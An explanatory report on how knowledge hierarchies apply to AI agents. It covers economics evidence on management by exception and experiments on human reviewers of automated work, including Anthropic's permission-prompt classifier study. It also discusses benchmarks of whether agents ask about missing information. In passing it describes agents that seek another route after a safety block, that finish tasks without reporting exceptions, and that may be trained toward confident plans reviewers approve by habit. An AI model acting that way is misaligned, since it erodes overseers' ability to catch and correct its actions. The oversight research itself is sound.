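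Cause and effect are harder to establish, because a firm that already trusts its plant managers may be more likely to buy planning software. Bloom and colleagues therefore used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the software company SAP is based. Firms twice as far away were about 24 percent less likely to have planning software, and distance should not otherwise affect who makes decisions in a plant. For intranets, they used differences between countries in the price of leased telephone lines, since prices matter more in industries that rely on those lines. Both methods gave larger effects in the predicted directions. However, distance and line prices were less strongly linked to use of the technologies than the researchers wanted, and when they used both methods together, only the result for planning software remained even weakly significant.

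Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg mention a case closer to AI, Paravisini and Schoar's study of a Colombian bank that introduced computerized credit scores. Managers then spent more of their time on the hardest decisions, as management by exception predicts.

### Layers in French firms

If a firm adds a manager at the top to deal with rare problems, everyone below needs less knowledge. Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2015), in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, tested this with records from 2002 to 2007 that cover about 90 percent of the value added in French manufacturing. They sorted employees into as many as four layers by occupation: workers and clerks, supervisors, senior staff, and directors. They used hourly pay as a measure of knowledge.

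When a firm added a layer, average pay in its existing layers fell by about 12 percent relative to the trend. When a firm dropped a layer, pay in the remaining ones rose by about as much. The next table converts their estimates for firms that added a single layer into percentage changes in pay:

| Change | Lowest layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one layer to two | −12% | New | |
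| From two layers to three | −5% | −23% | New |
| From three layers to four | −2% | −6% | −18% |

The largest cuts come in the layer just below the new manager, as the theory predicts, because the new manager's knowledge substitutes most closely for the knowledge of that layer. In firms that went from three layers to four, the new top manager earned more than four times the firm's previous average wage.

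Firms that grew without adding a layer raised pay in every layer, by roughly 1 to 2 percent for each 10 percent of growth, so the lower pay in firms that added one does not simply reflect growing firms hiring cheaper people. In the firms that added a layer, the whole distribution of pay in the existing layers shifted down, so they had not merely given their best-paid workers a new title. They rarely cut anyone's wages, but promoted or dismissed some of the better-paid people in a layer and hired others for less.

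One prediction, about the span of control, failed. The model predicts that less knowledgeable workers will ask more questions, so each manager should serve fewer of them and the upper layers should grow proportionally faster than the lower ones, but in most cases the lower layers grew faster. Caliendo and colleagues suggest that experienced people may take longer to hire, or that communication became easier as the firms reorganized. Either is possible, but the French data give little support for using the model to calculate how many people one manager can serve.

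The researchers also warn against reading their results as causal. The results show only that changes in size, layers and pay occur together, as the theory predicts. Pay is an imperfect measure of knowledge, since it also reflects bargaining power and labor law.

### Partners and associates

The division between workers and solvers is easier to see in law firms. Salaried associates generally handle the tasks that need less knowledge, while partners, who share in the profits, have deeper expertise. Garicano and Hubbard (2005), in *Managerial Leverage Is Limited By the Extent of the Market*, argue that lawyers in larger markets can specialize in narrower fields and learn them in more depth. The deeper a partner's knowledge, the more valuable it is to have associates handle the simpler work.

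Census data on thousands of American law offices in 1992 fit this account. In counties with twice as many jobs, the share of lawyers who worked in an office with at least one associate was 4.3 percentage points higher. Nearly all of the difference came from additional associates, so each partner in such an office had more associates. The pattern also appeared among small, isolated markets, which makes it less likely that differences between big-city lawyers' clients and other lawyers' clients explain it. It was stronger in offices that mainly served businesses and absent in those that mainly served individuals.

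About 11 percent of offices had exactly one associate, which is hard to explain if hierarchies exist to coordinate several subordinates or to make them compete for promotion. But a partner can save time by passing simple work to even one person.

Spans were small, and only 8 percent of the law offices had more associates than partners. These spans are not a direct guide for AI agents, because legal problems take a long time to explain and partners have their own work besides overseeing associates. But they do show that a knowledge hierarchy can be worthwhile even when each partner oversees only one associate.

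*The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2016) estimates that dividing work between partners and associates raises lawyers' output by at least 30 percent, compared with the same lawyers working without that division. In its model, a partner with *n* associates applies the partner's skill to (*n* + 1)^θ units of working time. If θ is 1, the team loses no time to coordination. If θ is 0.8, a partner and one associate get 1.74 units of useful time out of 2.

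Nobody can observe θ directly, but partners reveal it when they decide how many associates to hire. A partner who wants to maximize earnings should keep hiring until one more associate costs as much as they add, and at that point

θ = cost of one more associate/average revenue per lawyer.

The more partners are willing to pay for another associate relative to the revenue each lawyer brings in, the less time they must be losing to coordination. The method assumes that partners choose well and can solve every problem their associates can. The 30 percent figure is therefore an estimate of what the hierarchy is worth if the theory is right, and cannot be used to test the theory.

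Garicano and Hubbard, in *Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs*, also compared law offices in 1977 and 1992. Earnings became more unequal, and the ratios of partners to associates changed in ways that fit falling coordination costs.

### An AI assistant for support staff

These studies inferred who asked whom from job titles, pay and managers' survey answers, and none of them counted questions. A study of customer support came closer to measuring this directly, because it recorded what happened when workers suddenly had more knowledge available.

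In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant for customer conversations. The employer introduced it in stages, so they could compare workers who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers worked faster and did better work. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

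Customers also became less likely to ask for a manager, as Garicano's model predicts when knowledge becomes easier to acquire. Each manager could then support more workers, unless the remaining requests took longer to handle.

The match is imperfect because in the model the worker decides to ask for help, whereas here the customer asked for a manager. A customer may do that because the worker doesn't know the answer, or because the worker is slow or seems rude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customers were more polite to workers who had the assistant, so some of the drop in requests may reflect calmer conversations rather than better answers. Customers also don't ask for a manager when they accept a confident but wrong answer.

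It is also unclear whether the assistant made it easier for workers to acquire knowledge or took over part of the manager's job. A worker who reads a suggested reply and passes it on has learned nothing and has in effect asked software for help instead of a manager. Requests to human managers would fall in both cases, but if the assistant stopped working, workers who had learned from it would still need less help than they did before using it.

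Some evidence suggests that the workers did learn. The assistant also helped most with moderately rare problems, which workers had seldom met but for which the AI still had enough examples. It helped less with common problems, where workers had little room to improve, and with the rarest ones, where it had too few examples. In a knowledge hierarchy, those rarest problems are the ones that should reach the solver.

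The gains for less skilled workers are consistent with Ide and Talamàs's model, which implies that AI helps these workers when it can only give advice. An autonomous agent would compete with them, so the results provide little evidence about how support workers fare when an agent replaces them.

### Where solvers come from

In Garicano's basic model, solvers never need the workers' knowledge, so replacing the workers would not harm the supply of solvers. If agents did all the routine work, an organization could train people directly to handle exceptions.

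Most organizations don't seem to work like that. Many lawyers, for example, start as associates and later become partners. Bloom and colleagues assume in their version of the model that managers know everything their workers know. They suggest that managers may have learned it on the job, or that people have to learn easy tasks before hard ones.

Such overlap uses up little output in itself. If every solver in the worked example also had to learn what everyone below them knows, with the organization otherwise unchanged, the extra learning would use up only about 1 percent of output, because there are so few solvers. The loss becomes serious only if people need years of doing the work to learn the common problems, or the rare ones that build on them.

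The French data suggest that they may need those years. When firms grew without adding a layer, they increased knowledge by hiring people with more formal education, especially at the bottom. When they added a layer and needed less knowledge below it, they hired less experienced people. Caliendo and colleagues conclude that people learn to solve common problems through education and rare ones through experience. However, they had to estimate both education and experience, and their measure of experience covers all of a person's time in the labor market, so it doesn't show whether a good supervisor needs experience of the particular work below.

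If the 86 human supervisors in the worked example each stay in the job for 20 years, the organization needs about four new ones a year. If training takes five years and one trainee in three becomes good enough, about 13 people must start each year, and around 65 will be in training at any time. When the organization had 1,000 human workers, those 65 were among them, and their routine work covered the cost of their training. Once agents replace the workers, the organization has to pay 65 trainees whose routine work it no longer needs.

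Each firm would also prefer that others do the training, because a firm that spends five years preparing a supervisor may lose that person to a competitor that did no training. Routine work used to reduce this loss, because trainees had done five years of useful work before they left. Cutting junior posts also saves money immediately, while the resulting shortage of experienced people appears years later, perhaps under different managers.

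### What a trainee can offer an expert

The ratio of 2.7 that Garicano draws from work with Luis Rayo concerns this exchange of labor for training. A simple version of the exchange gives the same number. Suppose an expert working with AI can produce *E* a year, and an untrained person with the same AI can produce *A*. The trainee has no savings, so they pay for lessons with everything they produce until the training ends after *T* years.

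The expert can't teach everything on the first day, because the trainee would leave and use the knowledge elsewhere. If both discount future income at a rate *r*, a trainee who can already produce *x* a year will stay at time *t* only if

*x* ≤ *E* exp(−*r*(*T* − *t*)).

The expert therefore teaches gradually and gains a total of *TE* exp(−*rT*) in today's money. Longer training gives the expert more years of the trainee's work, but the trainee has to know less in the early years. The expert gains most when training lasts 1/*r* years, in which case the trainee starts out producing *E*/2.7.

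AI changes what the trainee could earn without the expert. Nobody will begin an apprenticeship unless it is worth at least as much as using the AI alone, which limits its length to ln(*E*/*A*)/*r* years. When *E*/*A* is above 2.7, this limit has no effect. Below that, the expert has to offer shorter training. The table assumes a discount rate of 20 percent:

| Expert's output relative to an untrained person's (*E*/*A*) | Length of training | Expert's gain, in years of their own output |
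|---|---|---|
| 2.7 or more | 5.0 years | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.5 years | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 years | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 years | 0.8 |

If teaching takes up the equivalent of one year of the expert's output, the bargain is still worthwhile at a ratio of 1.5 but not at 1.2. Until the bargain collapses, shorter training is good for trainees, because the model lets the expert teach as fast as they like and trainees learn the same things sooner. But where trainees have to wait for unusual cases to turn up, they may not see enough of them in two years.

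An employer could also pay for the training directly, as many do with courses. The calculation applies only when trainees have to work in exchange for their training.

### Could people learn the exceptions another way?

Routine work is a slow way to learn about exceptions. If one case in 50 is unusual and a junior employee handles ten cases a day, they meet one unusual case a week. A trainee who studies ten past exceptions a day covers a year's worth in about a week. An organization that runs AI agents could easily collect past exceptions for training, since every escalation leaves a record of what the agent asked and what the person answered.

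But someone has already labeled these cases as exceptions. A trainee who sees only exceptions gets no practice spotting them among ordinary cases, which is the skill that matters when an agent fails to escalate. Mixing in ordinary cases would help, but would save less time. The collection also omits problems that nobody noticed or that haven't happened yet.

Trainees could instead review the agents' work. That gives them many ordinary cases, and the organization gets some use out of their time. But they may learn to recognize a plausible answer without learning to produce one. To avoid this, a trainee could write down their own answer before seeing the agent's, but that duplicates the agent's work.

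The customer-support study offers some evidence that AI can act as a tutor, since workers with the assistant seem to have learned from it. However, they were still talking to real customers and had to decide whether to use each suggestion. The study gives no evidence that they would learn as much if an agent handled the conversations and they only read about them afterward. It also doesn't show that support workers became better managers, which would take years to find out.

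The case for keeping some routine work for people is therefore strongest where the exceptions are hard to describe in a written record. A programmer who has repaired a system for years may notice that a deletion request feels wrong before they can say why. For a question about refund policy, a good file of past cases may be enough. Where an organization can't tell which it faces, it could let trainees do a small share of the routine cases and compare them later with colleagues who trained only on simulations. (People who already supervise automated systems may also lose skills they once had, which is a different problem.)

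### How far the evidence applies to agents

The finding that easier access to knowledge and easier communication have different effects should carry over best to AI agents, because it depends on how hard it is to get knowledge or to communicate, not on anything peculiar to people. If software makes it easier for agents to reach a supervisor, operators who set the escalation rules have the same reason to centralize decisions as the firms with intranets. The estimated sizes of the effects are much less useful because they come from human managers in factories, and even there the model was partly wrong about the relation between layers and spans.

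An associate who hopes to become a partner has reason not to ask too many foolish questions, but also not to hide a mistake that could end their career. How often human workers escalate problems therefore depends on these motives as well as on what they know. An AI agent has no career to advance or protect, so its developers and operators have to create, through training and instructions, the caution that a firm gets partly from its employees' ambitions.

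The working hours of both workers and experts limit human hierarchies. A firm has to hire many more workers before twice as many questions reach its experts, and hiring takes time and money. An operator can start another hundred agents in a minute, but the supervisor has no more hours in the day. In the French firms, the lower layers often grew fastest, and there is even less to limit that growth with agents.

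Reputation may be the hardest thing to replace. After two years, a law firm partner knows which associate checks every citation and which one says "I'm fairly sure" when guessing, and can read their work accordingly. A programmer can learn an agent's habits in the same way, but a model update may change those habits overnight in every agent at once, and the programmer has to learn them again.

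## Experiments on people who review automated work

The solvers in Garicano's model never tire and need no background to answer a question, but people who supervise AI agents may tire and may need background. If agents ask permission for every command, a dangerous request arrives among dozens of harmless ones. If they ask only about exceptions, the supervisor has seen little of the work that led to the question. Most experiments on these situations come from aviation, but in August 2026 Anthropic published a large one on a coding agent.

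### One dangerous command among routine requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a classifier, an automatic check for risky actions, would make most of these decisions in new sessions instead. To support the change, Anthropic compared the classifier with human reviewers.

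One experiment used 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

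Just 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that it let through. These figures also show how the two would have done together:

| Who can stop a command | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| The tester alone | 143 (13.6%) |
| The classifier alone | 937 (89.0%) |
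| Either one | 943 (89.6%) |
| The classifier, but the tester can overrule it | 137 (13.0%) |

Having a person also review everything would barely improve on the classifier alone. Letting that person overrule the classifier would remove most of the protection, because testers approved 800 of the 937 commands it blocked. The last row assumes that people treat a flagged request like any other, which is probably too pessimistic. Still, escalating a risky action can be less safe than refusing it. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent often looks for another way to proceed after a block instead of asking the user. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, stay blocked unless the user leaves that mode or runs the command by hand.

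Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, the decline of a reviewer's scrutiny after many similar requests. But habituation during the session can explain only a small part of the failure, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. Unlike most of these testers, the reviewer in Turan's simulation caught everything at first and then tired.

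### How far to trust the result

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6 percent is only about two points either way, but the setting matters more. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and a programmer who might lose a real customer database would probably read more carefully. However, knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful. The result fits ordinary use, where people approve nearly every prompt, but it is a poor estimate of how often a programmer would catch a dangerous command at work.

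Anthropic describes the participants as professional testers in the text but as developers in a chart caption. It is therefore unclear how many could read a shell command well, which matters because even an alert reviewer can't judge a command they can't read.

The decline from 17 to 5 percent is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw one dangerous prompt, so the decline compares different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the prompt's position at random. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100 percent but be useless.

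Anthropic was announcing a product change and had built the classifier to catch destructive actions, so the comparison tested it under favorable conditions. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the company's announcement, accepts that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behavior. He points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still get through, and wants more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

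Even with these weaknesses, the gap is hard to dismiss, because ordinary users would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense only if they do so much more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts.

### When the aid is silent

Researchers knew long before AI agents that people are poor at watching for rare events. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes Norman Mackworth's clock experiments of 1948 to 1950, in which people's ability to detect rare signals fell steeply within the first half hour. Mackworth's subjects had to do all the watching themselves, whereas a supervisor of agents shares it with a machine.

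In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Linda Skitka describes an experiment on sharing monitoring work with an automated aid, which she, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centered on a screen while they also watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, the aid was right 88 times, silent during 6 events that needed a response, and wrong 6 times. The students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges were always accurate.

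| Average result per person | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses where the aid was right, out of 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed where the aid was silent, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong prompts followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the students' average performance but made them worse in the cases where it failed. With it, they gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and made about 6 more errors when it failed. If each of those errors did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary miss, the students would have done better without the aid.

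The second row matters most for management by exception, because an agent that does not recognize an exception sends no request, and its supervisor may take silence to mean that all is well. People without the aid missed only 3 percent of the events, so the events were not hard to see.

Students relied on the aid even though they thought it was less reliable than it was. On average, they believed it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for monitoring missed more events and followed more wrong prompts. Telling a supervisor that agents make mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent these errors.

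Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a display showed a false engine fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine, although they said afterward that the warning alone did not justify doing so. In a separate study, 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists.

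Asking reviewers whether they checked the evidence is not a safeguard. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to remember signs that they had expected but that had not been there. A log of which evidence a reviewer opened would be more reliable.

### Consent and exception in aviation

In aviation research, management by consent means the automation must wait for approval, while management by exception means it acts unless a person objects. A permission prompt is therefore a form of management by consent. Management by exception gives people less to do but makes inattention more dangerous, because actions go ahead if nobody notices them.

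In a survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation management strategies* found that pilots strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because they wanted control. They leaned toward management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. Automation had surprised 78.2 percent of the pilots at some point.

Requiring consent does not ensure that people understand what they approve. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction included incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. Pilots often failed to notice these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

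That result applies closely to coding agents. Suppose a programmer expects an agent's command to delete one unused table, but it also deletes every record that refers to that table. The programmer could easily approve the command because the expected part is correct. Noticing an extra effect is harder than judging a proposal that is wrong as a whole.

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell compared four levels of automation for supervising simulated military drones. Twelve people, three at each level, each supervised four drones for two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. At the highest level, the software armed and fired weapons by itself but gave the person up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

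People at that level understood the current situation best, perhaps because they had more time to watch. But they destroyed more wrong targets than people at the two middle levels, typically after a message had removed a target from the plan. Cummings and Mitchell see this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine does without looking for evidence against it. The difference was not statistically significant and may have been chance, since there were only eight such errors in the whole experiment.

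The level closest to management by consent produced the worst scores in busy sessions. That level also displayed predictions of future overload, which led people to spend time rearranging their schedules, so the poor result is weak evidence about consent itself. Cummings and Mitchell describe two earlier drone studies that were also inconclusive. Management by consent did better than manual control or management by exception in the first study, but the advantage disappeared in the second.

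The drone experiment challenges one assumption in the queueing models. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) measured why drones were left waiting. Waiting for a busy operator accounted for 5 percent of the delay in quiet sessions and 11 percent in busy ones. Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed attention accounted for 63 and 72 percent. Agents that announce their questions clearly should reduce this delay, but an agent that does not detect that it is stuck cannot alert anyone.

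### Taking over too late

A supervisor who notices a problem must still decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), studied a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would handle only exceptions. They gathered four experienced controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a simulated radar picture and gave them the rules of the future system. In the simulation, an aircraft lost its radio near two crossing streams of traffic, and its altitude and intentions were uncertain.

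One controller proposed taking control of all incoming aircraft, but others objected that this would suddenly create too much work. Asking every pilot to announce each maneuver would have flooded the controllers with messages. Controlling only the leading aircraft would have left controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same space. The controllers could have warned the other pilots about the silent aircraft, but could not have told them where it was going. Eventually one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?"

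Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Early intervention is hard to justify, because the problem may resolve itself and taking control is disruptive. If supervisors wait, intervention is easier to justify but harder to carry out, because the situation is already getting worse when they take over. Experience does not resolve the dilemma, because someone who intervenes early never learns whether it was necessary. The participants had no hard time limit, so the dilemma did not come simply from having to rush. But the study was a group discussion of invented incidents, so it does not measure how often supervisors would fail.

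An alarm at a fixed threshold sets the moment of handover in advance but does not remove the dilemma. The machine does all the work until the alarm, and then the person does. Claude Code's automatic mode has this kind of handover. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for approval of each action. The person then starts reviewing when the agent has already run into trouble, possibly after hours without looking at its work.

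Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine report increasing difficulty before it reaches its limit. While working on a fourth repair, for example, a coding agent might send a note that each of its last three broke a different test. The programmer could ignore the note or ask for details. Either way, a later request to abandon the approach would not surprise them. But notes also take up the programmer's attention, so an agent that sent one after every failed test would recreate the original problem.

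### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a system becomes able to do more by itself, its operators practice less and know less about its current state, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. In their account, users have to pursue their own goals while also checking that the agent acts safely. Agents produce plans and actions faster than anyone can review them, so people rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because they also get less practice at the underlying task, they become worse at noticing when a shortcut fails.

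Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop that older automation did not have, though they have not observed it from start to finish. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, training can favor such plans, which then encourage even less scrutiny. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval counts as evidence of good work.

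A reviewer may be inattentive, lack information about the work at hand, or have lost a skill over several years, and these effects are easy to confuse. The experiments with prompts and aids concern attention and information, and were too short to show lasting loss of skill. Much of the evidence on skill that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from people who used AI for other tasks, such as writing essays, rather than from long-term supervisors of agents.

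In a simulator study reported by Inside Science, 16 pilots faced simple failures of instruments such as the airspeed indicator and altimeter. They were fairly good at noticing problems but poor at working out the cause. Stephen Casner, who led the research, said that pilot training does not really teach people to plan such an investigation. Some of the weakness may therefore come from skills that pilots never learned, rather than skills they lost. Supervisors of AI agents also have to work out what went wrong after they notice a problem.

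Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but people may still learn which requests deserve attention. The experiments suggest that to learn this, they need some way to discover their mistakes, and a reviewer who approves a harmful command may never find out what it did.

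### Which remedies work

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to software and working practices. Agents could make people record their own view before seeing a recommendation, or group related actions into one review. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, give them regular practice without AI, and stop rewarding them for the number of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining these measures, but concede that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

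Some older experiments tested simple versions of these ideas. In a second study, Skitka had 144 students use the same simulator and an aid with the same kinds of error, either alone or in pairs. In half the cases, the word "Verify" appeared with each recommendation. The students also received one of three kinds of training:

| Training | Wrong prompts followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check the aid | 3.84 |
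| Told that they must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Told to check, and taught how people over-rely on aids | 2.59 |

Only the last kind made a statistically significant difference, and even with it people followed 43 percent of the wrong prompts. Nothing reduced the number of events that people missed when the aid gave no prompt. Neither a second person nor the word "Verify" reduced either kind of error.

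These results are discouraging because a second reviewer and a warning label are probably the two most obvious additions to an approval screen, but better versions could still work. The second student had to solve multiplication problems as well as help monitor, whereas a second reviewer could work separately and see the evidence first. The word "Verify" did not specify what to do. If a screen requires the programmer to enter the number of rows a command will delete, the programmer cannot respond by habit, though people may learn to copy the number without thinking about it.

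Mosier and colleagues found that accountability imposed by the experimenters did not significantly change pilots' performance. Pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Telling reviewers that they will take the blame is not a dependable substitute for giving them time and evidence.

The most practical of the proposals may be to plant known errors and measure what share of them reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment did this once per person, and an employer could do it regularly with harmless commands. If the true rate is near 50 percent, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 planted errors, or nearly five months for one reviewer at one each working day. Ten reviewers together would provide a team average in two weeks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring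 is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse it to rate staff. Reviewers may also learn to recognize the planted errors, which would make the measured rate too high.

### How many cases to send

Sending reviewers fewer trivial requests should help, but mainly by saving them time. If agents take 1,000 actions a day, five of them dangerous, a person who reviews them all and catches 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones stops an average of 0.68 a day. If a filter sends the person only 20 of those actions, including four of the dangerous ones, and the person catches 17 percent of these, the early-session rate, the average is still 0.68, but the person reads only a fiftieth as many requests.

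Cutting the number of requests from 1,000 to 20 saves the reviewer time, but they will stop more dangerous actions only if they use that time to check the remaining requests more carefully. At ten seconds each, 1,000 requests take almost three hours. Spread over 20 requests, the same time allows more than eight minutes for each, enough to open the database or test a backup. If the reviewer then catches three of the four dangerous actions, they stop more than four times as many as before.

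None of these experiments establishes how many requests a person can safely review in a day. Anthropic reported a lower rate at 50 prompts, but that was not a limit below which people were reliable. An operator would have to find the limit by planting errors at different request volumes and levels of difficulty.

When agents send fewer requests, the programmer supervising them sees less ordinary work and depends more on the agents to notice exceptions. A random sample of work that no agent escalated can provide some of the missing context. If 2 percent of that work contains a mistake and the programmer examines ten pieces a day, they will encounter about one mistake a week. The sample won't catch most errors, but it shows what agents fail to report and gives the programmer practice at finding it. It should arrive separately from urgent requests so that reviewing it doesn't delay them.

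### What a request should contain

A short question with a recommended answer takes the reviewer less time to handle, but the reviewer may also approve it without thinking. The students followed wrong prompts even though correct gauges were on the same screen, so making evidence available is not enough. The request to delete the table could show, next to the proposed command, independent evidence that the table is unused and backed up.

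The request should also show what the command will do beyond what the programmer asked for, since the 757 pilots were most likely to miss effects they hadn't asked for. If a deletion affects four other tables, the request should list them at the top. It should also say whether someone can reverse the action, and for how long, to help the programmer decide whether the question needs an answer now. For an unusual and serious decision, the software could ask what result the programmer expects before it shows the agent's proposal. If it did this for every harmless command, programmers would soon click through without thinking.

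## Tests of whether agents recognize and report exceptions

A well-designed request helps the supervisor only if the agent sends one. Garicano's model assumes that a worker who cannot solve a problem knows it and passes it up. An AI agent may not notice that a case is unusual, or it may notice and finish the task without telling anyone.

### Noticing that something is missing

In 2026, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask for information at the right times. Half of the 300 tasks were software repairs and half were questions to answer with a database query. The researchers put three to five gaps into each task, which could be missing facts, ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, which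 gave the missing information if the question concerned one of the gaps and otherwise replied that it was irrelevant. The researchers dropped any task that agents could solve more than 5 percent of the time without asking.

They scored the questions in two ways. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a real gap. The combined score is

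2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall),

which is low if either number is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80 percent but a precision of 8 percent, and scores only 14.5 percent.

The next table shows the results for two of the four models. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and type of task | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
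|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The models had the skill to do most of the work but missed many of the gaps. Each task required every answer, so finding most of the gaps was not enough. An agent with an 80 percent chance of finding each gap would find all four in a task only 41 percent of the time.

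Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models did worse on software tasks than on database tasks because they know so much about ordinary engineering practice. When a software task leaves out a detail, the models fill it in with a common default, which looks reasonable but may be wrong for the project. An undefined business term in a database task is easier to notice.

Most gaps also became visible only after the work had begun. Claude Opus 4.6's recall fell from 61 to 11 percent when it had the task description but could not look at the database. An approval step in which the agent lists its questions before starting and then works alone would therefore miss most gaps of this kind.

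### How current models do

Models have improved a great deal since then. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* keeps a ranking that includes models from late 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

The ranking's scores are unlabeled, but their values and margins of error are consistent with the percentage of the 300 tasks that each agent solved, probably in at least one of three attempts. The margins, about four to six points, are too wide to separate the top two models. Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher here than in the original study, so these scores can be compared with each other but not with those in the earlier table.

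If the score does measure solved tasks, the best agents now find every gap in nearly four out of five tasks. In the spring, the best model in the study solved about a quarter. However, a supervisor normally gets one attempt instead of three.

The ranking is less informative about whether agents stay silent when they should. It does not show how many questions each agent needed, and every task in it contains gaps, so an agent that always assumes something is missing is never wrong. In real work, many instructions are complete. *AM-Bench* (2026) is better suited to testing this because it runs each task in a fully specified version as well as in versions with something missing or ambiguous.

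The software around a model also affects how often it asks questions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding tools on the same kind of task. With their normal settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7 percent of tasks and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3 percent. Some of the tools discouraged questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code. When the researchers added detailed instructions about when to ask and a separate tool for asking, Codex rose to 53 percent, but Claude Code rose to only 15 percent.

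Codex and Claude Code responded to different instructions. Codex asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5, when warned that it would fail the task if it did not ask. Claude Code responded more when the researchers withdrew its permission to infer answers from the existing code. An operator who changes tools therefore has to test the escalation instructions again. Not letting an agent infer anything from the code also has a drawback, because the agent will ask the programmer about things it could have looked up.

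Developers can also train agents to ask questions. Elfeki and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to do this. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and earned a bonus based on the share of gaps it found. On 30 database tasks that it had not trained on, its combined score rose from 18 to 46 percent, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 4 to 21 percent. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and one trained only on software tasks improved on database tasks.

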